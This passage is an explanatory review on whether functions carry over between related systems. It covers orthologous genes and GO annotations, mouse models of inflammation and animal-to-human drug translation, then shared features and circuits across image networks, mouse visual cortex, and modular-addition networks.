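Chen and Zhang (2012), in *The Ortholog Conjecture Is Untestable by the Current Gene Ontology*, doubted that GO could settle the matter even with these corrections. They found 31 pairs of human and mouse orthologs that had identical protein sequences and had been studied together in the same articles. Eight of the pairs shared no annotations from those articles, although none of the articles explicitly mentioned a difference in function. Some supposedly experimental annotations came from another species, such as one for a human gene that was based on an experiment with the monkey version. If curators have already assumed that orthologs do the same thing, researchers cannot use their annotations to test that assumption.

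Chen and Zhang used RNA sequencing data from ten sets of human and mouse tissue samples to compare gene expression, which is how actively cells use a gene. They found that expression was generally more similar between orthologs than between paralogs. *Tissue-Specificity of Gene Expression Diverges Slowly between Orthologs, and Rapidly between Paralogs* later supported the conjecture with a different measure of expression. This evidence avoids the biases in GO, but two genes can be active in the same tissues and still have different functions.

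Glover and Liberles (2025), in *Perspectives on Orthology During the Quest for Orthologs*, sum up recent work as showing that the conjecture holds as a tendency, with exceptions. *A Multi-level Perspective on the Evolution of Orthologs and Their Functions* (Langschied, Iruegas and colleagues, 2025) recommends that biologists treat equal function as a hypothesis and look for evidence against it before they transfer an annotation. The protein's biochemical activity may have changed, or the process it contributes to may have, as with yeast's cell-wall genes. The paper gives the example of some proteins that help build ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins. Both eukaryotes and the single-celled archaea have these ribosome-building proteins, but the archaeal versions lack parts that matter for the activity in eukaryotes.

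PAN-GO's curators use evidence from paralogs as well as orthologs and decide family by family where a function changed, so the method does not require the conjecture to hold for every pair of genes. It does depend on accurate experimental records. If many annotations listed as human came from experiments on monkeys or rats, the share with direct human evidence would be lower than 38%. Chen and Zhang did not know how common such cases were.

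### How far annotations can travel

Biologists studying a species with few gene annotations often borrow them from a better-known species. They take a list of genes, such as those that become more active during an illness, and test which functions appear in it more often than expected. Lee and Park (2026), in *How far can you borrow?*, measured how well this works at different evolutionary distances. They treated six well-studied species, including the mouse, zebrafish, rice and budding yeast, as if they had no annotations. For each one, they borrowed annotations from 15 to 22 other species and compared the results with those from the species' own experiments. To avoid circularity, they removed any borrowed annotation that could be traced back to the species under test.

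The results got worse in all six cases as the source species became more distant. With the most distant sources, results for zebrafish and rice were no better than comparing random sets of terms, while those for mouse, fruit fly and yeast stayed above that level. Functions in basic processes such as metabolism and the cell cycle transferred reliably even from distant species, but those in development, immunity and behaviour did not.

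Altenhoff and colleagues had found almost no decline with evolutionary distance when they compared individual pairs of orthologs. The results may differ partly because Lee and Park's lists included genes with no detectable ortholog, as biologists' lists do in practice. Such genes receive no annotations from the other species, and they become more common as the distance grows.

### What the annotations leave out

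An annotation can be correct but too general to be of much use. In one family of cytochrome P450 genes, 18 human genes inherit the term "xenobiotic metabolic process", meaning they help process foreign chemicals. That function evolved more than a billion years ago. Different human cytochrome P450s have since specialised in different chemicals, but GO has no terms for these differences, so the annotations don't identify which enzyme breaks down a particular drug. Because of these missing terms, the PAN-GO models also probably underestimate how much human genes have changed recently.

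The method also cannot infer a function unless someone has demonstrated it experimentally in at least one member of the gene family. In the 2025 set, about 30% of human genes had either no annotations or annotations of only one of the three kinds. Another 994 human genes, most of which encode short proteins, did not belong to any of the families, and only 114 of them had experimental annotations.

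A second version of the human set has since raised coverage to 84% of genes. Coverage is lower for other organisms, which Aleksander and colleagues attribute to the experiments available so far. On average, PAN-GO covers 78% of the genes in a vertebrate, 54% in a fungus, 43% in a plant and 35% in an archaeon.

### Why 62% of annotations is not 62% of the work

The 62% is a share of annotations, so it doesn't measure how much work other species have saved. An annotation may represent a single test or years of research, and the total depends on which terms the curators chose to keep. Somebody also had to do the original experiment in a mouse or yeast. Transferring the result saves the effort of repeating that experiment on the human gene. To measure the saving, one would need to know how long the human experiment would have taken and whether anyone would have done it.

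The 62% can also understate what other species contributed. Lee and Nurse used yeast to find human *CDK1*, but any function that researchers later confirmed in human cells would count as having direct human evidence. Over 70% of the annotations with direct human evidence also have evidence from a model organism, but the totals do not show which came first. Where the model organism evidence came first, researchers may have used it to decide which human gene to study and what to look for. The 62% does not measure any time this saved.

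## Mouse experiments as predictions about human disease

Mouse data support about 60% of the annotations that PAN-GO gives to human genes, but those annotations record only what a protein does. Doctors need harder predictions, such as whether a drug that saves a mouse with blood poisoning will also save a patient. The answer depends on thousands of genes acting together in a whole body, and on how closely the illness researchers produce in the mouse resembles the patient's.

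### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Severe burns, injuries and infections can cause inflammation throughout the body. By 2013 researchers had run nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs meant to block this response in critically ill patients, and all had failed. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) tested whether gene activity changes in similar ways in mice and patients with these conditions.

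They used white blood cells from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 patients with burns, and four healthy volunteers who had received a low dose of endotoxin, a bacterial toxin. The mouse data came from standard models of the same three conditions. For each gene, the researchers took the largest change in expression compared with healthy controls. They kept the 4,918 genes whose expression had at least doubled or halved in one of the human conditions and for which they had data on the mouse ortholog.

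The measure of agreement was R², the square of the Pearson correlation, which is 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one. Gene changes in human injuries and human burns had an R² of 0.91. No mouse model had an R² above 0.09 with any human condition. The mouse genes changed in the same direction as their human orthologs 47% to 63% of the time, where chance alone would give 50%.

Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reanalysed the same datasets but kept only genes that had changed significantly in both species, and accepted much smaller changes, of 1.2-fold or more. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the genes, from most increased to most decreased, and ignores the exact size of each change. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.68, and 77% to 93% of the genes changed in the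 same direction in mice and humans.

The different statistics make the gap look bigger than it is. An R² of 0.09 is a correlation of 0.3, so it is fairer to compare a correlation of at most 0.3 with one of 0.43 to 0.68. Seok and colleagues also tried a rank correlation and got similar results, so most of the disagreement must come from the choice of genes.

Suppose, for example, that 100 genes change in patients, and 30 of them also respond in mice, 27 in the same direction. The other 70 don't respond in mice, so any small changes researchers measure in them are noise, and about 35 will match the human direction by chance. Agreement is then 90% (27 of 30) among genes that respond in both species, but about 62% (27 plus 35, of 100) among all the genes that respond in humans. Each figure falls within the range that the corresponding paper reported.

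The 90% figure shows that responses shared by mice and humans usually go in the same direction, and the 62% figure shows how little of the human response the mice reproduce. Neither matches the situation of a drug developer, who has a result from mice but doesn't yet know which genes will respond in patients. Selecting genes by their response in mice would imitate that situation. When Seok and colleagues did this as a check, the correlations for the mouse data rose only slightly, to 0.22 at most.

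### What later analyses made of the dispute

Takao and Miyakawa blamed the earlier result on "inappropriately biased methodologies" (quoted in the blog post *Pick one*, 2014). Shay, Lederer and Benoist (2015) sided with them in a letter to the journal, *Genomic responses to inflammation in mouse models mimic humans*. Others objected that the reanalysis had excluded the genes on which the species differed.

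Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment*, agreed with that objection. When they applied the reanalysis method to more of the original datasets, 121 of 137 comparisons gave significant correlations, so they could not use it to separate better mouse models from worse ones. They then tried a method that uses all the measured genes instead of a selected subset. They grouped the genes into pathways involved in inflammation and scored how well the pathway changes in one dataset predicted those in another.

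Pairs of human datasets scored 61% on average, human–mouse pairs 48%, and pairs of mouse datasets 44%. Mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and mice whose intestines researchers had punctured to cause an infection scored 62% as a group against most human datasets, about the same as human datasets scored against each other. Mice that swallowed a bacterial toxin showed no correlation with the human datasets. In the 2013 analysis, the intestinal-puncture model had barely correlated with human burns, with an R² of 0.03.

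Mouse models seem to predict human disease better when researchers compare pathways rather than individual genes. It is less clear whether this helps drug developers, since a drug binds to a particular protein. Weidner and colleagues accept this but argue that most such drugs are meant to change a pathway, so it makes sense to compare pathways.

Some of the differences between the mice and the patients had little to do with species. Burns covered 25% of the mice's bodies but a median of 53% of the patients', and the patients had also received drugs, surgery and intensive care. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* also questions the comparison of genetically uniform mice with a varied group of people. Other differences are biological, such as sensitivity to endotoxin. It takes 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight to kill most strains of mice, while 0.00003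 milligrams per kilogram can send a person into shock.

According to Harvard Medical School's *Of Men, Not Mice*, the 2013 researchers said their results could not be applied to other uses of mouse models.

### How many animal-tested treatments reach patients

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, found 122 systematic reviews of how well treatments carry over from animals to people, covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. For each treatment, they looked for the first animal study, the first human study and the first randomised controlled trial (RCT), which assigns participants to treatment at random. They counted a treatment as approved if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it or if British or Swiss medical guidelines recommended it.

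New treatments need time to get through trials, so the main results cover only the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old.

| Disease area | Treatments | Any human study | RCT | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Musculoskeletal | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
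| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

Circulatory diseases make up more than half of the sample and lower the average. The approval rate for the other 115 treatments is roughly 10%. Rates for the smaller areas are very uncertain, since the 20% for cancer is only three of 15 treatments. Among treatments that reached each stage, the median time from the first animal study was 5 years to a human study, 7 to an RCT and 10 to approval.

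The 5% is the share of treatments tested in animals, whatever the result, that went on to approval. *The 5% Problem*, an article on how other researchers have used the figure, instead describes it as the share of treatments succeeding in animals that go on to approval. The figure doesn't measure how often predictions from animals fail, because half of the treatments never reached a human study. Another 49 treatments had their first recorded animal study after their first clinical trial, so that animal work could not have been a prediction.

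The approval rate also depends on what counts as success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of rodent studies of acute injuries, classified 83 drugs that had gone on to clinical trials. Only three were new drugs approved for the condition studied in the rodents, but another 29 had approval for a different condition.

### Why low approval and high agreement can both hold

The same 2024 review reports 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. For 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each, Ineichen and colleagues compared the share of clinical studies that were positive with the share of animal studies that were positive. The ratio pooled across treatments was 0.86, which does not mean that a treatment that works in animals has an 86% chance of working in patients.

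A ratio of 1 would mean only that positive results were equally common in animals and people. If 80% of studies were positive in both, an animal study and a clinical study picked at random would still disagree about a third of the time. Treatments that do better in people than in animals can also offset those that do worse. *Animal to human translation*, an earlier review, describes a more direct test in which researchers compared animal and human results for six treatments, one by one. The results agreed for three.

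The ratio can be high while approvals are rare partly because it leaves out treatments that nobody tried in people, which still count against the approval rate. A treatment can also have a positive clinical study and still be far from approval. Many early trials are small and have no control group, and the reviewers classified each result by the study's own conclusion, which may have been too favourable. Overall, 62% of the clinical studies were positive, compared with 50% of the RCTs.

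Animal studies and early trials may agree because they share the same faults. Ineichen and colleagues think this is the likelier explanation for the low approval rate, though they also consider that strict rules may hold back useful treatments. They point to melatonin and stem cells for stroke, which looked promising in animals and early trials but have not become standard care. Across neurology the ratio was 0.99, although many neurological treatments, including some for Alzheimer's disease, did well in animals and have had little practical use.

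### Species differences and weak experiments

When a treatment works in mice but fails in people, the cause may be a difference between the species or a poor mouse experiment. Ineichen and colleagues describe a comparison of 37 stroke treatments that helps to separate these explanations. The benefits were smaller in early clinical trials than in animal studies, and smaller still in large late-stage trials. A difference between species cannot explain the second drop, because both sets of trials were in humans. The researchers who made the comparison blamed small studies, differences in what the studies measured, and animal experiments that lacked randomisation or blinding (keeping the people who judge the results from knowing which animals got the treatment).

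Other animal experiments test treatments under different conditions from those patients face. Researchers often try stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, whereas most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped and people after about 19.4 minutes. A drug that works only in the first ten minutes would fail in the human trials even if mice and humans responded to it identically.

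Better experiments would not have prevented every failure. Natalizumab worked against multiple sclerosis in animals and people, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect caused by a virus that rodents don't carry. In 2006, six healthy volunteers were given the antibody TGN1412 in its first human trial, and within minutes all of them had a life-threatening immune reaction. Monkeys had tolerated doses up to 500 times higher. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) attributes the difference to the antibody's target, CD28, which works differently in monkeys and humans.

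No one has worked out how much of the overall failure rate each cause explains. Ineichen and colleagues suggest a comparison with medical devices, which engineers develop largely without animals. If devices also rarely reach approval, the low rates may be due more to the general difficulty of developing treatments than to the use of animals.

### Brain circuits in mice, monkeys and people

Neuroscientists also study animals to learn about people, and some have tested whether related brain regions work the same way across species. They recorded from the motor cortex, a region that helps control movement and is homologous across many mammals, while mice, monkeys and humans made movements such as reaching. They compared neural dynamics, meaning how the combined activity of many neurons changes over time. The dynamics during movement were more alike across the three species than across different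 brain regions in the same person. The dynamics also differed less across species than between preparing and carrying out a movement in the same monkey.

The detailed paths of this activity did differ between species, reflecting differences in how they moved. The researchers also manipulated artificial neural networks trained to reach, and concluded that the similarity across species probably comes from shared constraints on the circuits. This is good evidence that the activity of whole populations of neurons is similar across species. It does not establish that damage to the circuit, or a drug acting on it, would affect a person's movements in the same way as a mouse's.

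The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective* warns against generalising from the few species that dominate the field, mainly mice, fruit flies and a small worm. Researchers who study one species can mistake an adaptation to its surroundings for a general principle. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, for example, a receptor called Gr28b.d seemed to belong to a circuit devoted to avoiding high temperatures. But other fruit fly species have versions of the circuit with different structures and temperature ranges, each suited to the temperatures the species prefers.

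Even closely related mammals can differ in this way. One species of deer mouse lives among dense plants and runs from threats, and a midbrain region called the dorsal periaqueductal gray regulates its escape. A related species lives on open sand dunes and tends to freeze, and the same region does not regulate escape in that species. So studying a mouse may be a good way to learn how the human motor cortex produces a reach but a poor way to learn how another species of mouse responds to danger. The essay recommends comparing close relatives that live in different habitats, but acknowledges that nobody knows how many species researchers must examine before calling a circuit's function general.

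### US regulators since 2025

In April 2025 the FDA published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, which covers the tests that developers run before giving a drug to people. It proposes replacing many animal tests with human cells grown on chips, computer models and other laboratory methods. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that the agency wants animal studies to become the exception within three to five years. Later that month the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of US medical research, announced a new office to expand research based on human biology, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA and NIH announce initiatives to reduce animal testing*.

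The FDA began with monoclonal antibodies, which are lab-made versions of immune proteins. For decades, developers of these drugs for conditions other than cancer tested them on primates for six months. Draft guidance from December 2025 would let them stop after three months if they also assess the risks more broadly, and in some cases skip the primate tests. A second draft, from March 2026, sets out how developers can show that an alternative method is good enough. They must define what the method is for, show that it is relevant to human biology, document how it performs, and show that it can support the decision at hand.

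In its April 2026 progress report, the FDA justifies the change partly by citing the 2013 inflammation study, but does not mention the 2015 reanalysis. The 2013 study is also weak support for the policy because it concerned mouse models of disease, which researchers use to find out whether a treatment might work, while the FDA's plan is about whether drugs are safe.

TGN1412 is a more relevant example, because the monkey studies were safety tests. The FDA says that tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict reactions like the one in 2006. But according to the title of the paper it cites on TGN1412, one of these tests, on whole blood, predicted the reaction poorly. Alternative methods therefore need checking against human outcomes, just as animal tests do.

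The agency acknowledges that validated alternatives exist only for some purposes, such as detecting skin allergies and impurities that cause mutations. It has none yet for harm to a developing fetus or for the effects of taking a drug long-term.

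## Curve and frequency detectors in image networks

Unlike mice and people, separately trained image networks have no common ancestor, so researchers have to look inside each one to see whether it has the same features. At first they matched neurons that respond to the same photographs. Later they compared how different networks compute a particular feature, and one such feature may have a counterpart in the mouse brain.

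### Matching neurons by their activity

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained several networks and tried three ways of matching their neurons. They paired each neuron in one network with a single neuron in another, matched one neuron with several in case one network divides up a job that a single neuron does in the other, and matched groups with groups. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), which borrowed the method for networks that balance a pole, Li and colleagues found that image classifiers reliably learn edge detectors resembling Gabor filters in their early layers, but that features closer to the meaning of an image sometimes differed between networks.

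In this method, researchers show two networks the same photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and correlate the neurons' activations. They could mistake a fur-texture detector for a dog-body detector, as *Zoom In* warned, because ImageNet contains about a hundred breeds of dog and much of the fur in it is on dogs. The two neurons would respond differently to a fur rug or a hairless dog, but a few such pictures among thousands would hardly lower the correlation. To tell the two detectors apart, researchers have to choose pictures that should produce different responses, or examine the weights that produce each response.

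### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds to curves at one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Neurons that use curves to detect something else, such as a circle or a spiral, don't count as curve detectors, and neither do neurons that detect straight lines or sharp corners.

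The researchers gave seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves:

1. When they adjusted an image to activate one of the neurons as strongly as possible, the image filled with curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activated a neuron most strongly contained curves at the expected orientation. Those that activated it moderately contained less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
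3. The neurons responded as expected to artificial curves on various backgrounds, and only weakly to straight lines and corners.
4. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's response faded and the next one in the family became active.
5. The weights leading into a neuron amount to a method for detecting curves. Earlier, cruder curve detectors excite it when they find short curves running along the right path, and inhibit it when those curves face the opposite way.
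6. Later neurons use the output to detect shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. The researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original.

The first four arguments concern what the neurons respond to, and the other three concern how the network computes and uses those responses. A fur detector that happened to correlate with a dog detector would probably fail at least one of the seven tests for a dog detector. Olah and colleagues allow that curve detectors might also respond to other inputs, but these must be rare or have weaker effects.

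### High-low frequency detectors

Curves are an obvious thing for a vision system to detect, and neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in animals. The second feature, the high-low frequency detector, was a surprise. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes 15 of these neurons in the layer before the curve detectors. They respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurry area on the other. Fine detail has a high spatial frequency, meaning that light and dark alternate over short distances.

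A typical image that activates these neurons shows the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head in focus against a blurred background. The neurons also respond to the text of a watermark and to brushed metal next to a shiny screen. They often respond at the edges of objects, but a change in frequency is enough to activate them even where no object ends.

To test this, the researchers generated images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, then varied the angle and the ratio between the two patterns' frequencies. Each neuron responded over a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

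The weights show that all the detectors take input from the same two clusters of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. One detector might be excited by fine texture on its left and coarse texture on its right, and inhibited by the reverse. Another combines the same inputs at a different angle. The researchers confirmed the two clusters with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that breaks a large table of weights into a few simpler patterns.

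In the next layer, the detectors mainly help find the boundaries of objects. Eight of the 20 neurons there that connect most strongly to them take part in some kind of boundary detection. These neurons mostly respond the same way whichever side has the fine detail.

### The same detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues found both kinds of detector in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, three image classifiers with different architectures. Schubert and colleagues also found frequency detectors in InceptionV4. In the four networks whose depths they compared, the frequency detectors appeared 29% to 33% of the way through the layers. Schubert and colleagues also found candidate frequency detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, though only for three directions.

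The frequency detectors come close to the standard of proof set in *Zoom In*, because their wiring also matches across networks. Schubert and colleagues factored the weights in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and again found one pattern for fine textures and one for coarse textures, arranged almost symmetrically. This is much stronger evidence than correlated activity, but it covers only one simple feature in a handful of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. For these other networks, the researchers also relied mainly on generated images and factored weights, and did not repeat every test they had run on InceptionV1.

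In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah wrote that every vision network he had studied had high-low frequency detectors, but some of the largest seemed to split them into finer types. One network, which he thought was InceptionV3, had separate detectors for medium against low frequency and for high against medium. Other networks had various detectors for contrasts in texture.

If this pattern is general, a researcher who understands the detector in a small network may find several partial counterparts in a large one, much as one mouse gene can have two human orthologs. Olah considered a comparison with duplicated genomes but thought it weak, because evolution starts from an actual copy and training a larger network does not copy neurons.

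### Dimensions shared by many networks and the human brain

Studying one feature in such detail takes a lot of work, so it can't show how much of a network is shared. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, instead scored more than 200,000 dimensions automatically. Their measure scores each dimension separately, whereas most measures of representational similarity give one number for a whole layer.

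The dimensions are principal components. The first principal component of a layer is the direction along which its activations vary most from image to image. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For each dimension *d*, the researchers used linear regression to predict its value on each image from the activations of another network, and tested the prediction on images they had not used to fit it. They repeated this for *m* other networks and averaged the accuracy:

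universality of *d* = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

A score near 1 means that all the other networks contain the information in that dimension, and a score near 0 means that none does. The researchers applied this to four sets of networks:

| Networks | What differs between them | Dimensions scored |
|---|---|---|
| 20 copies of ResNet-18 | Random starting weights | 36,596 |
| 19 classifiers trained on ImageNet | Architecture | 149,743 |
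| 9 copies of ResNet-50 | Training task | 43,132 |
| 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18 | Random starting weights | 9,413 |

In all three trained sets, most dimensions scored close to 0, even when the networks differed only in their starting weights. A small minority, in both early and late layers, scored close to 1. The most universal dimensions in one late layer grouped photographs by subject, such as animals, food or sports. Each dimension counts equally, however much it varies, so the low scores don't mean that most of what a network does is unique to it.

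Chen and Bonner then compared the networks with human brains instead of with one another. Using brain scans of eight volunteers looking at 872 photographs, they measured how well activity in the visual cortex predicted each dimension. The dimensions that networks shared with one another were also the ones they shared with the volunteers. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions hardly changed its overall similarity to the human brain.

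The untrained networks, which served as a control, also had some universal dimensions, because photographs have regularities that survive a series of random filters. A high universality score alone therefore doesn't show that networks have learned the same thing. But the dimensions shared by untrained networks were much less similar to brain activity, so image statistics and random filters can't explain the whole result.

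For the preprint *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, researchers selected images and sentences on which models agreed or disagreed. They found that the degree of agreement predictably affected how well the models matched the brain. They conclude that high-performing models resemble brains because both converge on the same representations.

The fur-and-dog objection still applies to both studies. If one network's activity predicts a dimension in another, the two contain related information about those photographs, but they may compute it differently. Also, a principal component is a mixture that follows the largest variation, so it may not correspond to a single recognisable property such as a curve.

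### Circuits shared by pairs of models

More recent work uses sparse dictionaries to look for shared features that people can interpret. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one sparse autoencoder on several vision models at once, so that the dictionary entries active for one model can also be used to reconstruct another model's activations. The shared entries range from colours and textures to parts of objects and whole objects.

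Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from features to circuits in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*. They trained a joint cross-layer transcoder on each pair of large vision models. Cross-layer transcoders are related to SAEs, but they learn to reproduce what a network computes across its layers instead of reconstructing the activations of one layer. For each class of image, such as "rabbit", the researchers reduced the dictionary to the features that each model needed, which gave one circuit per model. Then they kept only the features that appeared in both circuits.

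Typically a few hundred shared features remained, and these gave 89 to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds more features from the joint dictionary remained in only one model's circuit, which Thasarathan and colleagues interpret as the two models weighting shared concepts differently. The percentages are relative to the full circuits' accuracy, so they don't measure how much of the original models' accuracy those circuits preserve.

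Training a joint dictionary may also create some of the agreement it finds. Suppose again that one model has a fur detector and the other has a dog-body detector, and that 100 photographs activate at least one of them and 98 activate both. On each of those 98 photographs, the penalty in the SAE formula is 2λ for two separate entries of strength 1 and λ for one merged entry. Merging lowers the total penalty by 98λ but adds reconstruction errors on the other two photographs. Unless those errors add up to more than 98λ, training will favour a single "shared" feature even though the models detect different things. A limit on the number of entries also favours merging. Other penalties can weaken the effect, and researchers could check for it by training a separate dictionary on each model and matching the entries afterwards.

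Thasarathan and colleagues also ran a test that is harder to pass by accident. They transferred a class from one model to another without training the receiving model further. As in Lee and Nurse's yeast experiment, a part from one system had to work in another. But the human protein worked directly with yeast proteins, whereas this transfer relied on a dictionary the researchers had already fitted to both models.

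### A similar pattern in the visual cortex of mice

In 2020 Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if artificial networks could predict a previously unknown feature that was then found in biology. Curve detectors could not provide this evidence because neuroscientists already knew of them. Some neuroscientists suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

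Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described neurons in mice that look much like them. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first part of the cortex to process what an animal sees. The researchers showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording from thousands of V1 neurons, then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They could test far more images on this "digital twin" than they could show a mouse.

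For each neuron, they used the twin to generate the most exciting image they could, then 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible. The twin predicted that each of the 20 would produce at least 85% of the response to the best image. When the researchers showed these images to the living mice, the average response of the same neurons was 75%.

The images showed that many neurons divide their receptive field (the area of the view to which a neuron responds) into two parts. They respond to a fixed pattern in one part and to almost any piece of a certain texture in the other, so the texture can shift without much effect. To test this, the researchers built new images with one fixed part and one shifting part, and the neurons responded 86% as strongly as they had to the earlier sets. They responded only 31% as strongly when the texture could shift across the whole receptive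 field. Further checks ruled out eye movements and contamination from neighbouring cells as explanations.

The resemblance to the network detectors is in the frequencies. In about three-quarters of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the shifting part favoured finer detail than the fixed part. The researchers also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes and ran these images through the twin. For 99% of the neurons, the most exciting image contained a boundary. The two sides of the boundary differed only in frequency for 39% of neurons, only in stripe angle for 22%, and in both for 38%. Most simulated classic V1 cells, which respond to simple edges and stripes, favoured uniform stripes with no boundary.

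These results support a similarity between the two systems, since both contain neurons that respond to fine detail beside coarse detail and may use them to find boundaries. But the match is incomplete, because the mouse neurons are defined by one fixed part and one shifting part, while Schubert and colleagues describe only a contrast in frequency. Many of the mouse neurons also respond to differences in angle. With natural photographs, frequency had a weak effect on the twin's predicted responses, with median correlations of 0.09 for the shifting part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

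The boundary tests also used the twin, not mice. The twin is itself a convolutional network, so it might be biased towards features that such networks learn easily. But the two-part images worked in living mice, and the method gave the expected results for simulated classic cells, which are both evidence against such a bias.

Ding and colleagues searched without assuming what they would find, rather than testing a prediction from artificial networks. This makes it less likely that they read the network feature into their data, but it also means that nobody had specified in advance how close a match would have to be. In their discussion, they say the mouse neurons' properties closely parallel those of the network detectors and may be a common feature of biological and artificial vision. They had used stronger wording in the abstract of their preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary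 visual cortex* (2025), where they suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract leaves this out.

For a direct comparison, researchers would need to test the network detectors with the same procedure as the mouse neurons, to see whether they also respond only to a fixed pattern on one side and keep responding when the texture on the other side shifts. They would also need to look for such neurons in monkeys, because V1 is organised differently in mice and primates.

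## How networks learn modular addition and represent numbers

Addition modulo *n* means adding two whole numbers, dividing by *n* and taking the remainder. For example, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because 8 + 6 = 14, and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. This is written 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). The rule specifies everything a network should compute, and there are only *n*² pairs of inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them. By contrast, nobody can write down everything an image classifier should compute, so researchers who find a detector in one can't say how much of the network is still unexplained. Small networks trained on modular addition are among the best understood, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether they all use the same method.

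### The Clock method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of the input, in this case the two numbers. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but began to answer the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

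The network had learned to arrange the numbers around circles. On a circle of frequency *k*, each number lies *k* × 360°/*n* further round than the one before. An ordinary clock face has *n* = 12 and *k* = 1, so each step is 30°, and 8 + 6 works like this:

1. Place 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°.
3. Score every possible answer by how close its angle is to 60°. The number 2 lies at exactly 60°, so it wins.

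The score for a possible answer *c* is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/*n*. It reaches its maximum when *c* is the correct sum. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, so to add two angles it has to multiply these values together:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. A formula using only these frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in its outputs. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, performance improved slightly. This is strong evidence that the network relied on those frequencies, but weaker evidence about how it combined the two angles.

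Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the idea to other mathematical groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members, in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers modulo *n* form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Mathematicians can represent each member of a group as a matrix (a table of numbers), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the members they represent. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn such matrices, multiply them, and compare the product with each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one set for each frequency, so the method of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

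In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, trained on the 120 rearrangements, two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variance in the outputs. But other networks learned different sets, in a different order, depending on the seed and the training settings. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Someone who had studied one network would know what kind of circuit to look for in the next, but not which of the possible circuits it contained.

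### The Pizza method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the first method its name and reported a second. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed, so that it always gave both inputs equal weight. They concluded that the standard transformer used the Clock method, while the other averaged the two points and worked with the midpoint, which lies inside the circle. On the clock face:

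1. Place 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°, as before.
2. Take the midpoint. It lies at 210°, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre of a circle with radius 1.
3. Double the angle. The result is 420°, or 60°, which is 2.

This method doesn't require the network to multiply its inputs. It needs only something like an absolute value, which is easy to build from neurons that pass on positive totals and output zero otherwise. The score for each possible answer is

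|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

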